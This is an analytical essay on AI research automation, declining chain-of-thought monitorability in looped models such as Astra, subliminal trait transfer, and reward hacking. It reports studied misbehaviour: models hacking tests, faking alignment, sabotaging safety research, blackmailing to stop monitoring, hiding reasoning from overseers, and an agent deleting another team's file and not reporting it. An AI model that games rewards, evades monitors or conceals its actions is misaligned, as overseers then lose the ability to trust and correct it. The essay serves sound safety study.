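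The middle term is the hardest to measure. The product reaches 1 when each extra point adds about 15% to research effort, which is where the paper's threshold comes from. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, the paper estimates that a point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived. At that rate, doubling efficiency leads to about 50% more research effort, but it would have to lead to 100% more for the acceleration to sustain itself.

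A loop below this threshold can still make research much faster. The three terms currently multiply to about 0.59. If people and chips kept growing at a steady rate, a loop of that strength would eventually raise the pace of progress to a steady level about 2.4 times what it would be without feedback (1 ÷ (1 − 0.59)). METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration is therefore compatible with a process that does not run away. If the loop strengthened to 0.8, progress would eventually be five times as fast as without feedback.

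The result also depends heavily on how fast training efficiency is improving. The table varies this rate, using published estimates that the paper cites, and keeps the paper's other assumptions.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per point | Strength of the loop if a point adds 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.49 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.59 |
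| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.67 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.23 |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the condition is already met. But research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would weaken the loop. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress would help narrow the range, but it redacted them from METR's report.

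Even a loop that passes the threshold could soon weaken. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, and the cut can never exceed 50%, however efficient that part becomes. Cunningham and his co-authors call such a temporary speed-up a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making models run faster, and less with choosing architectures.

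The speed of progress is therefore a poor guide to whether the loop has passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a number like the one epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects. When the number exceeds 1, each improvement leads to later improvements that add up to more than the original. The first rounds may be too small to notice, so AI development could pass the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress could also be very fast below the threshold, for example because companies are buying more chips.

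Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on research automation. He projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

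Such forecasts assume that AI will take over the remaining tasks at about the same rate as the earlier ones, although Claude has so far found choosing what to research much harder than doing the research. They also depend on the shape of the curve used to extend the trend. The share of research that Claude leads rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. A straight line through those two points reaches 50% in January 2027 and 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same points, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, passes 50% in October 2026. The straight line gives 46% for December 2026 and the S-shaped curve gives 86%, so Anthropic's next few figures should show whether either is close.

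## A test case: architecture and readable reasoning

Automated researchers could change the design of AI models as well as their abilities, and a redesign might remove some safety properties, such as readable reasoning. In 2025, researchers warned that new architectures could make models' reasoning unreadable. In September 2026, a news report said that OpenAI had built its Astra model with the kind of architecture they had warned about. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute have since measured how well an overseer can follow Astra's reasoning. Overseers can follow less of it than they could with earlier models, though the new architecture may not be the main reason.

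### Why models write out their reasoning

Each layer in a Transformer can use what lower layers computed for the current token and earlier ones, but nothing passes from a higher layer to a lower one. A model with 100 layers can therefore perform at most 100 sequential steps of calculation before it has to produce its next token. Researchers call this limit the model's depth. Hashim (2026) notes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even today's frontier models can't solve a complex problem in a single pass through their layers.

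Writing out its reasoning lets a model get around the limit, because it feeds each token it writes back into its first layer. The next pass can then build on a result that took all the layers to compute. By writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a 100-layer model can chain together up to about 100,000 steps, instead of the 100 possible in one pass. The text serves as the model's memory for intermediate results, like the notes a person makes during a long sum.

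Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this the "externalized reasoning property": on hard enough tasks, a Transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but writing understandably is only a tendency that models learn from human text in pretraining, and a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings.

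The text is especially useful to an overseer if training rewards only the final answer. The model then earns no reward for making its reasoning look good, so it may write down plans that would be punished in an answer. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after reading a malicious web page. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, their chains of thought were one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told *Fortune*.

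### The 2025 warning

The paper by Korbak and colleagues was a joint statement by researchers from rival companies, government and universities, including Pachocki. It claimed that monitoring the chain of thought, though imperfect, offered a rare chance to see what an AI system intends, and that companies should invest in it alongside other safeguards.

Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons why such monitoring might work. Sometimes a model can't do a task without writing, so the overseer is sure to have something relevant to read. At other times the model could do the task without writing but tends to write anyway. This tendency is less reliable, because a model could lose it through training or drop it once it learned that somebody was reading. The researchers could not say how much of the early success of monitoring came from models needing to write and how much from this tendency.

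They called the opportunity fragile because it depends on how companies train models now. More reinforcement learning could make the text drift from ordinary English, since the reward doesn't depend on whether people can follow it. Developers could also train the chain of thought directly, to make it shorter or less offensive, and so teach the model to write what looks acceptable. Even if developers don't train the chain of thought, training a model to give pleasing answers may change its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A new architecture could also let a model reason at length in its internal numbers, and it might then not need to write down any thoughts.

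The paper mentions a further danger in its discussion of limitations. As models learn to do more complex reasoning internally, fewer tasks will require them to write it out. This will happen as models improve, even if nobody decides to change their design or training.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If the scores fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They said a developer that chose an architecture with unreadable reasoning should explain the decision in the model's system card, the safety document that companies publish with a new model. But they thought a small loss of monitorability might be worth accepting if training the reasoning directly made a model behave much better.

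Later work found that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from two families on tasks that they could not do without writing. On difficult medical diagnoses, the patient's sex strongly influenced the models' answers, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned it. A model has to write down the steps it can't fit into one pass, but a bias may take no extra steps, so the model can leave it out.

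### How recurrent depth works

Recurrent depth, also known as a looped Transformer, makes a model deeper without adding weights. Suppose a model has 60 layers. A token passes through the first 10 layers once, then through the next 40 three times, with the output of each round becoming the input to the next. The weights are the same in every round, but their input changes, so the model can build on its earlier results. The last 10 layers then turn the final result into probabilities for the next token.

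Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give the general rule:

effective depth = layers used once + (number of loops × layers in the loop)

The invented model stores only 60 layers but has an effective depth of 20 + (3 × 40) = 140. A real example is Ouro, a family of small open models from ByteDance. The larger version has 48 layers and normally runs all of them four times, which gives it an effective depth of 192.

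Companies like the method because they can get more ability out of a smaller, cheaper model. But it is difficult to oversee because results pass from one loop to the next as long lists of numbers, which nobody can read like a sentence.

Researchers use "neuralese" for the extreme version, in which a model does its long reasoning in such numbers and writes almost nothing. *What is neuralese?* explains that this is attractive because internal numbers can carry much more information than words. A token chosen from 200,000 possibilities carries at most about 18 bits, while a large model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers.

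A model that loops a few times per token is still far from this. To solve a problem that needs 100,000 sequential steps, a model with a depth of 100 has to write at least about 1,000 tokens, and doubling the depth to 200 only reduces that to about 500. The overseer loses some of the text but still has plenty to read. But on a problem that needs 150 steps, the deeper model may not have to write anything. A modest increase in depth therefore affects short pieces of reasoning most, and a company that kept adding loops would extend the effect to longer ones.

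### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. According to Hashim, Greenblatt wrote that the change, if the report was right, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded with an expletive. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

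Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If one leading company loops its model's layers a little, others can copy it and loop theirs more, until nobody can follow the models' reasoning. This is a reasonable argument for an absolute rule against recurrence, because companies can check whether a rival uses it more easily than they can agree on how much is safe, and each small increase would look harmless next to the last.

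Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring and that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023, before models wrote long chains of thought. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the use of recurrence to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki also predicted that monitoring could get harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper and by then working at OpenAI, took the same view. Gizmodo reported him as saying that monitorability had fallen because the models had become more intelligent.

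If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra must still write a great deal to solve very long problems. But GPT-4 is an odd comparison, because the critics wanted to know how much had changed since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was shallower than GPT-4, depth could have more than doubled from Sol to Astra. Depth also sets only an upper limit on how many steps a model can take in one pass. Two models of equal depth can differ greatly in how much useful reasoning they do in a pass, and Pachocki expected the trouble to come from this difference.

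### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in how well overseers can monitor the model's chain of thought. To measure this, the company gave Astra tasks and had a second model answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint in the prompt had influenced Astra's answer. The second model saw Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both.

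Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. When it wrote at length, most of the gap closed. This fits OpenAI's December 2025 finding, from the same set of tests, that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. But in two of the test settings, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. Its reasoning gave a plausible independent case for an answer that the test material had influenced.

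Two other results help to explain the decline. With its written reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models. OpenAI also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to offer customers a version with written reasoning switched off, but the ordinary version has less need to write out its reasoning if it can do more without it.

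The other result is about how well models can control their reasoning text. OpenAI asks a model to solve a problem while following a rule about that text, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might also be able to shape its reasoning for an overseer. Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

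In March 2026, OpenAI described models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for monitoring, and found that this control fell quickly with more post-training. Within six months, that finding no longer held, as control rose during reinforcement learning in Astra.

OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes are not the particular cause of the increase in control. That statement doesn't cover the growth in unwritten reasoning, which OpenAI found had accompanied the increase in control. Recurrence could therefore still have contributed to the decline by helping Astra reason without writing.

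Some of the disclosures were more encouraging. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text, so the relevant reasoning should still appear on tasks that require writing. Monitors given only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra more often acknowledged in its answers what had influenced them. Astra also seemed to behave better. Across 54,218 simulated coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of its runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. Astra is also harder to monitor, so some of the fall may reflect missed cases, but these are unlikely to explain the whole difference because monitoring of its actions improved.

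OpenAI thus followed the 2025 advice to measure and publish. Under the EU's code of practice, such reporting is a formal filing to the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The company also promised not to accept a further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not said what the limit is. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that the ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

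### Whether architecture was to blame

OpenAI tested Pachocki's explanation in November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect both unwritten reasoning and control. Unwritten reasoning improved as pretraining perplexity fell, and some architectural changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control.

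The link with perplexity makes sense, because a model can't write out intermediate steps during pretraining. When a textbook states a problem and then gives the answer, the model has to predict the answer in a single pass. It can lower its loss by learning to solve more of the problem internally, so pretraining directly rewards reasoning without writing.

This supports Pachocki's prediction that monitoring would get harder even without a change of architecture. It gives much less support to the idea that architecture played no part in Astra's case, since Wang, Low and colleagues found that some designs increase unwritten reasoning. Pachocki co-wrote the study, and OpenAI has an interest in the answer, but the conclusion that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent is hardly flattering to the company. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought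 monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with pretraining and also thinks that designs such as looping can add to the effect.

The effects of architecture and pretraining are hard to separate, because a looped model does more computation on each token and may predict text better as a result. If so, some of the apparent effect of lower perplexity would come from the design. Researchers could test this by training models with different numbers of loops to the same perplexity, then comparing what each could do without writing out its reasoning. If models with loops consistently did better, the design would be contributing something beyond its effect on perplexity. draganover asks every leading company to publish how its models' unwritten reasoning changes with perplexity.

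Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang have run the closest public experiment. They gave Ouro models a hint to the answer and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the model had used it. Their score allows for answers the model could have found without the hint. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right without the hint and 80% with it. At least half of its correct answers with the hint must then be due to the hint. If the monitor detects hint use in 30% of all the correct answers given with the hint, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%.

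The researchers then changed the number of loops and kept the weights the same. In one version of the test, they told the model not to mention the hint. For the smaller model, the scores on three of the eight kinds of task fell clearly:

| Task | Score with 4 loops (the normal setting) | Score with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

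Performance on most tasks was about the same at the deeper setting, so the decline did not come from a general loss of ability. On the other five kinds of task, the score for reading the reasoning stayed about the same. The researchers also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no consistent difference in monitorability, though those models also differed in training data.

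More loops can evidently make reasoning less readable, but a looped model's reasoning is not always less readable than an ordinary model's. Ouro is also tiny, with 1.4 or 2.6 billion weights, and eight loops is twice its normal number. The result is a reasonable cause for concern if a company keeps adding loops, but only weak evidence about a frontier model that uses a few.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of frontier models, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute had predicted such a decline in May and has tracked it in pre-release tests. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working, including problems that would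 take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested before got beyond problems of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

The increase from six minutes to 40 could have come from a new architecture or from OpenAI's pretraining, which improved unusually fast in 2026, and the figure alone doesn't show which. Some of the other weaknesses appeared in models from more than one company, which makes them harder to attribute to a choice that OpenAI made. The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

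Developers may be able to slow it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write informative reasoning made them easier to monitor, including models whose monitorability had already declined. Nobody yet knows how much of this improvement would remain after further training, or if models came to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Such training also strengthens only a model's tendency to write down its reasoning, which is the less reliable of the two foundations that Korbak and colleagues described. It can't restore a model's need to do so.

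The tests OpenAI published in December 2025 still worked on Astra nine months later and detected the decline in readability, which is some support for the view that existing tests carry over to new models. But a company could not have safely assumed that Astra's reasoning would be as readable as Sol's, whatever Astra's architecture.

Keeping the old architecture would not have been enough to preserve readable reasoning either, because the evidence suggests that better pretraining also leads models to do more of their reasoning without writing it out. A company can promise not to loop its layers, and others can hold it to that promise, but it can hardly promise to stop improving its pretraining. If automated researchers sustain OpenAI's 2026 rate of pretraining improvement, they could make models' reasoning much harder to read without inventing a new architecture.

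## How new training methods, optimisers and data affect other safety properties

Companies change the training data and reinforcement learning tasks for almost every new model, but seldom change the basic architecture. Automated researchers will probably change the data and tasks even more often. Experiments on both kinds of change have found safety failures that ordinary checks would miss. Some models have picked up another model's traits from data that seemed unrelated to them. Others learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere.

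### Traits that pass through synthetic data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on only the outputs that contained nothing but numbers. The student still became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

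The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The teacher and student also had to start from the same pretrained weights or behave very similarly.

Cloud and colleagues proved why a shared base matters when the training steps are very small. In simplified form, suppose that some training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any piece of text, the teacher's outputs then change by about J × d, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to imitate those outputs moves by

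student's step ≈ η × Jᵀ × (J × d)

Here η (eta) is the size of the step and Jᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

d · (student's step) ≈ η × |J × d|²

A square can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the two models had started from different weights, they would have different tables, and the overlap could be negative. The proof gives only the direction of the movement, so the effect could still be too small to notice.

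In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it write 30,000 number lists. They kept only the lists made of digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Each copy then wrote the lists used to train the next. The original model never named owls in 300 attempts. The model trained to prefer owls named them in every answer, its successor in 56% of answers and the tenth generation in 21%.

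The trait could also persist without appearing in a model's answers. Vo and colleagues had trained every generation with Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. When they removed it, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers. But using a probe, they still found that the models' internal activity had shifted in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers'. They then took the difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation model and the original model, and added it to the original's activity. With no system prompt, the original now named owls in 19% of its answers.

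A developer who tested only without the system prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone. The probe would not have helped much in practice either, because the researchers needed both the teachers and knowledge of the trait to build it.

It is mildly reassuring that the trait lost most of its visible effect, because Jack Clark's calculation assumed that uncorrected errors accumulate over generations. Vo and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Roe and colleagues, in which seven traits mostly faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which a developer would probably notice. However, both teams started each generation from a fresh copy of the base model, and a company that kept training the same model might get a different result. Vo and colleagues also chose two of their three chains because an unusually large share of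 the teacher's lists had passed the filter.

### How far the effect reaches

Nief and colleagues think subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a training method that freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits how complex it can be. When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers at rank 32, but in only 10.3% at rank 512, close to the 8.9% before training. Across the animals they tried, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the weights. Removing the system prompt also reduced the rank-32 student's rate from 50.4% to 12.9%.

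If they are right, synthetic data is much less worrying in pretraining, which changes every weight, than in low-rank fine-tuning. But the effect was most reliable in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose. Another group also found the effect only with low-rank training, but regards this as part of how the effect works, not as a reason to dismiss it.

Later experiments found more ways for teacher models to pass traits to students. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), models picked up animal preferences from filtered paraphrases of ordinary sentences, and the effect was strong for two of the five animals tested. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the first case in standard reinforcement learning, where the teacher only scores the student's attempts and its trait passes through the scores. Vo and colleagues cite a finding by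 Aden-Ali and colleagues that ordinary language can carry a trait between different architectures. If so, using a teacher with a different base model from the student's gives only partial protection.

Most of this work used harmless animal preferences, but the exceptions matter more for safety. Earlier researchers had used one task to pass on misalignment, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) uses the same task to pass on animal preferences. It also presents a method that identified and blocked hidden traits without reducing the student model's performance.

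Models within an AI company normally share a base model. One model may write training data for another, score the other's attempts in reinforcement learning, and run as thousands of automated researchers that do both. A flaw in that model could therefore reach its successors even if someone read all the data and removed every suspicious example.

A company could record which model produced each dataset and each set of scores, to help it trace a trait back to its source. Where safety matters most, it could also use a teacher built on a different base model from the student's. It could test every student under several system prompts, and would need to check for more than the teacher's known faults, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait can appear in the student as a different trait.

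### Cheating that spreads

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to cheat by exploiting loopholes in the program that scores its attempts, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks with such loopholes. The model learned to exploit them, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging safety research, reasoning about harmful goals and pretending to share its developers' aims.

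The researchers found three remedies. They could close the loopholes so that the model never learned to cheat, give it safety training on a wider variety of tasks, or tell it during training that cheating was acceptable, which is known as inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour did not spread. This is probably because a model that breaks rules for reward becomes more inclined to break rules in general, and cheating with permission does not break a rule.

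In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. They then scored its misbehaviour from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a new monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague to gain influence.

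The five runs without a remedy ended with scores of 0.25 to 0.36. When the prompt included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models cheated but scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny tested whether developers could give this permission earlier, through training data. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model seemed to accept the idea and defended it in debate, so anyone relying on questions about its beliefs would have expected it to misbehave less. But after reinforcement learning it misbehaved more than the untreated model, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55.

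One of the inoculation prompts also became unreliable on the model that had read the documents. This is a small example of a danger in fast research. One team might find that a change to the data is harmless, and another that a safety remedy works, but the remedy could fail once the company puts both into the same model. Automated researchers would produce many more such combinations, and testing each change separately would not reveal these failures.

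Jose and Stastny also report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they used. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it, much as changing the system prompt hid the preference for owls.

Developers could instead punish cheating whenever a monitor detects it, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for avoiding this. When the monitor flags an attempt, the model learns from it only in a separate set of weights, which developers delete after training. In the paper's experiments, this also removed cheats that the monitor had not caught. The experiments used only small models and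 simple monitors, so the method is promising but not yet ready for use.

Loopholes also occur in tasks that researchers did not design to contain them. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models learned to exploit flaws in all four scenarios during ordinary reinforcement learning, without being told to cheat. OpenAI reports that several of its frontier models reasoned explicitly during training about what the grader would reward. A model that behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it could pass a safety test but behave differently when it doesn't expect to be graded.

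Pre-release tests can also miss serious misbehaviour. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that the model can't solve without breaking the rules. The new tests should catch a repeat of the failure, but Anthropic wrote them only after it knew what to look for.

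### Whether limits on pretraining would make things worse

Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan replied in December that pretraining loss was a useful measure but that basing limits on it had drawbacks. One drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment.

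凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some preliminary evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If 1% of those environments had a loophole, the company would have dozens to find. Automated researchers can build new environments faster than people can inspect them, so the number of loopholes could grow with the amount of research.

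A limit on loss would give companies a reason to shift their effort. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index (149 to 137). A limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the less capable model. Lorica notes that Kaplan also said companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods.

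None of this shows that reinforcement learning is riskier than pretraining for the same gain in ability. Better pretraining also carries risk, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down. A limit might therefore preserve some readable reasoning while leaving overseers with more cheating to catch. Researchers could test Kaplan's claim by training two models to the same ability, one mainly through pretraining and the other mainly through reinforcement learning, and comparing how they misbehave.

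They would also need to know which parts of reinforcement learning make bad traits more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring these effects. If flawed environments caused most of the harm, companies could fix them and safely do more reinforcement learning. If the harm came from optimising hard for any score, fixing environments would help less and Kaplan's objection would be stronger.

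### How much one company's models can differ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from a security startup, gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

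Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. This gap can't be attributed to a particular training method, because the two models may also differ in size and purpose. Even within the Gemini 4 family, Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice Neon's rate.

Some companies' models differ much less. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 0.8% and 1.1% of runs, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Still, a customer who had seen only Neon's result could not have predicted how often Flash cheats. If a company's name is such a poor guide to how its current models behave, it gives little reason to expect a good result from the next one.

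### Inspection tools on other architectures

The evidence on tools for looking inside models is more encouraging. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three methods designed for Transformers on recurrent networks, including Mamba and RWKV. These networks carry a compressed record of earlier text from one token to the next, as do the linear attention designs in ASI-ARCH's search.

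One method finds the difference between a model's internal activity when it shows a behaviour and when it doesn't, then adds that difference to the model's activity to change what it writes. Another translates the activity at each layer into a guess about the next token, so researchers can see how the prediction develops from layer to layer. A third tries to recover the right answer from the internals of a model that has learned to give false answers in certain conditions.

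Most of the techniques worked, and the researchers could improve some of them by using the compressed record. This is evidence that a company could switch away from the Transformer without losing all of its inspection tools. But researchers still had to compute new directions for each network, so results from one network would carry over less easily than the methods did. The recurrent models of 2024 were also far less capable than today's frontier systems, and success on them doesn't show whether the tools can follow long unwritten reasoning in a looped model.

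A tool may need adjustment even when the architecture stays the same. Vo and colleagues could most easily make the original Qwen model talk about owls by changing its activity at layer 26 of 28, whereas earlier researchers had steered other traits in the same model at layers 16 and 20. The probe built from the teacher models that preferred owls still worked on the tenth generation, but a simpler probe built from the original model's representation of an owl no longer gave a clear result in two of the three chains.

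### Optimisers

A new optimiser can reach the same loss with different weights, and those weights can behave differently on new inputs. A model with only two weights is enough to show this. Suppose its output is

output = a × first input + b × second input

and its only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and a correct output of 5. Both weights start at zero. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, so a moves twice as far as b, and training ends at a = 2 and b = 1. Adam rescales the steps so that both weights move equally, and training ends with each at about 1.67.

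Both models now fit the training example perfectly, so their loss is zero. But given new inputs of 0 and 3, the first outputs 3 and the second outputs 5, and nothing in the training data favours either answer.

Two large models with the same low loss must make similar predictions on most ordinary text. They can differ more on inputs that the training data covers poorly, such as strange or hostile requests, and safety tests concentrate on those cases. The 0.57% improvement in loss that OPTScientist's new optimiser achieved over Muon therefore does not show whether a model trained with it would refuse the same requests as one trained with Muon.

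Two of the experiments on other changes come close to testing this. Nief and colleagues used the same kind of data but varied how much training could alter the model, and a hidden trait appeared or disappeared. Hu and colleagues changed which weights could learn from flagged attempts, and the model stopped cheating. Neither experiment compared optimisers, but both results depend on how training turns data into new weights, which the optimiser also determines. In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of the same model on the same data, one with Adam and one with Muon, until their losses matched. They would then compare refusals, and check whether cheating spread equally far in both models and whether a probe fitted to one worked on the other.

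### Which properties have held

The table combines these results with the findings on readable reasoning. "Shown to fail" means that a failure occurred in at least one experiment or real case. "Untested" means only that none of this work measured the combination.

| Safety property | New architecture | New optimiser | New reinforcement learning | New synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained good behaviour | Untested | Untested | Shown to fail: cheating led to wider misbehaviour, though inoculation prompting prevented this in some models | Shown to fail: students picked up hidden traits, and documents approving of cheating made later misbehaviour worse |
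| Readable reasoning | Mixed: extra loops made small models harder to monitor on three of eight kinds of task | Untested | Shown to fail in part: it can increase a model's control over what it writes | Shown to fail in part: it can also increase that control |
| Inspection tools | Mostly shown to hold, on recurrent networks in 2024 | Untested | Untested | Mixed: one probe still worked after ten generations, and a simpler one became unclear |
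| Safety tests | Shown to hold in one case: OpenAI's existing tests detected Astra's less readable reasoning | Untested | Shown to fail: Anthropic's audits missed severe misalignment | Shown to fail: a different system prompt hid a trait, and stated beliefs did not predict behaviour |

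## Whether safety research would speed up as much as capability research

When a safety method stops working on a new kind of model, someone has to find a new one. Leike and others expect automated researchers to do much of this work, but safety research can keep up with new models only if automation speeds it up about as much as capability research.

Lermen doubts that safety research would speed up as much as capability research, because capability research is easier to score. Much of capability research is also engineering, which agents already do well, while some safety research depends on judgements that nobody knows how to check.

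### How people check research

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate is "number go up" research, where people judge a change by whether it improves a precise measure, such as pretraining loss. Capability research has many such measures, and safety research has some, including how often a model flatters its user or complies with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its refusals).

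In "normal science", such as physics or biology, researchers also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Later experiments tend to expose their mistakes. Carlsmith puts a lot of safety research in this category, such as experiments on whether auditors can find an aim that someone has deliberately trained a model to hide. He expects this work to be about as hard to automate as other sciences. It has some advantages, because safety researchers can examine a model's internals and rerun it as often as they like, and their experiments often need less compute than capability experiments.

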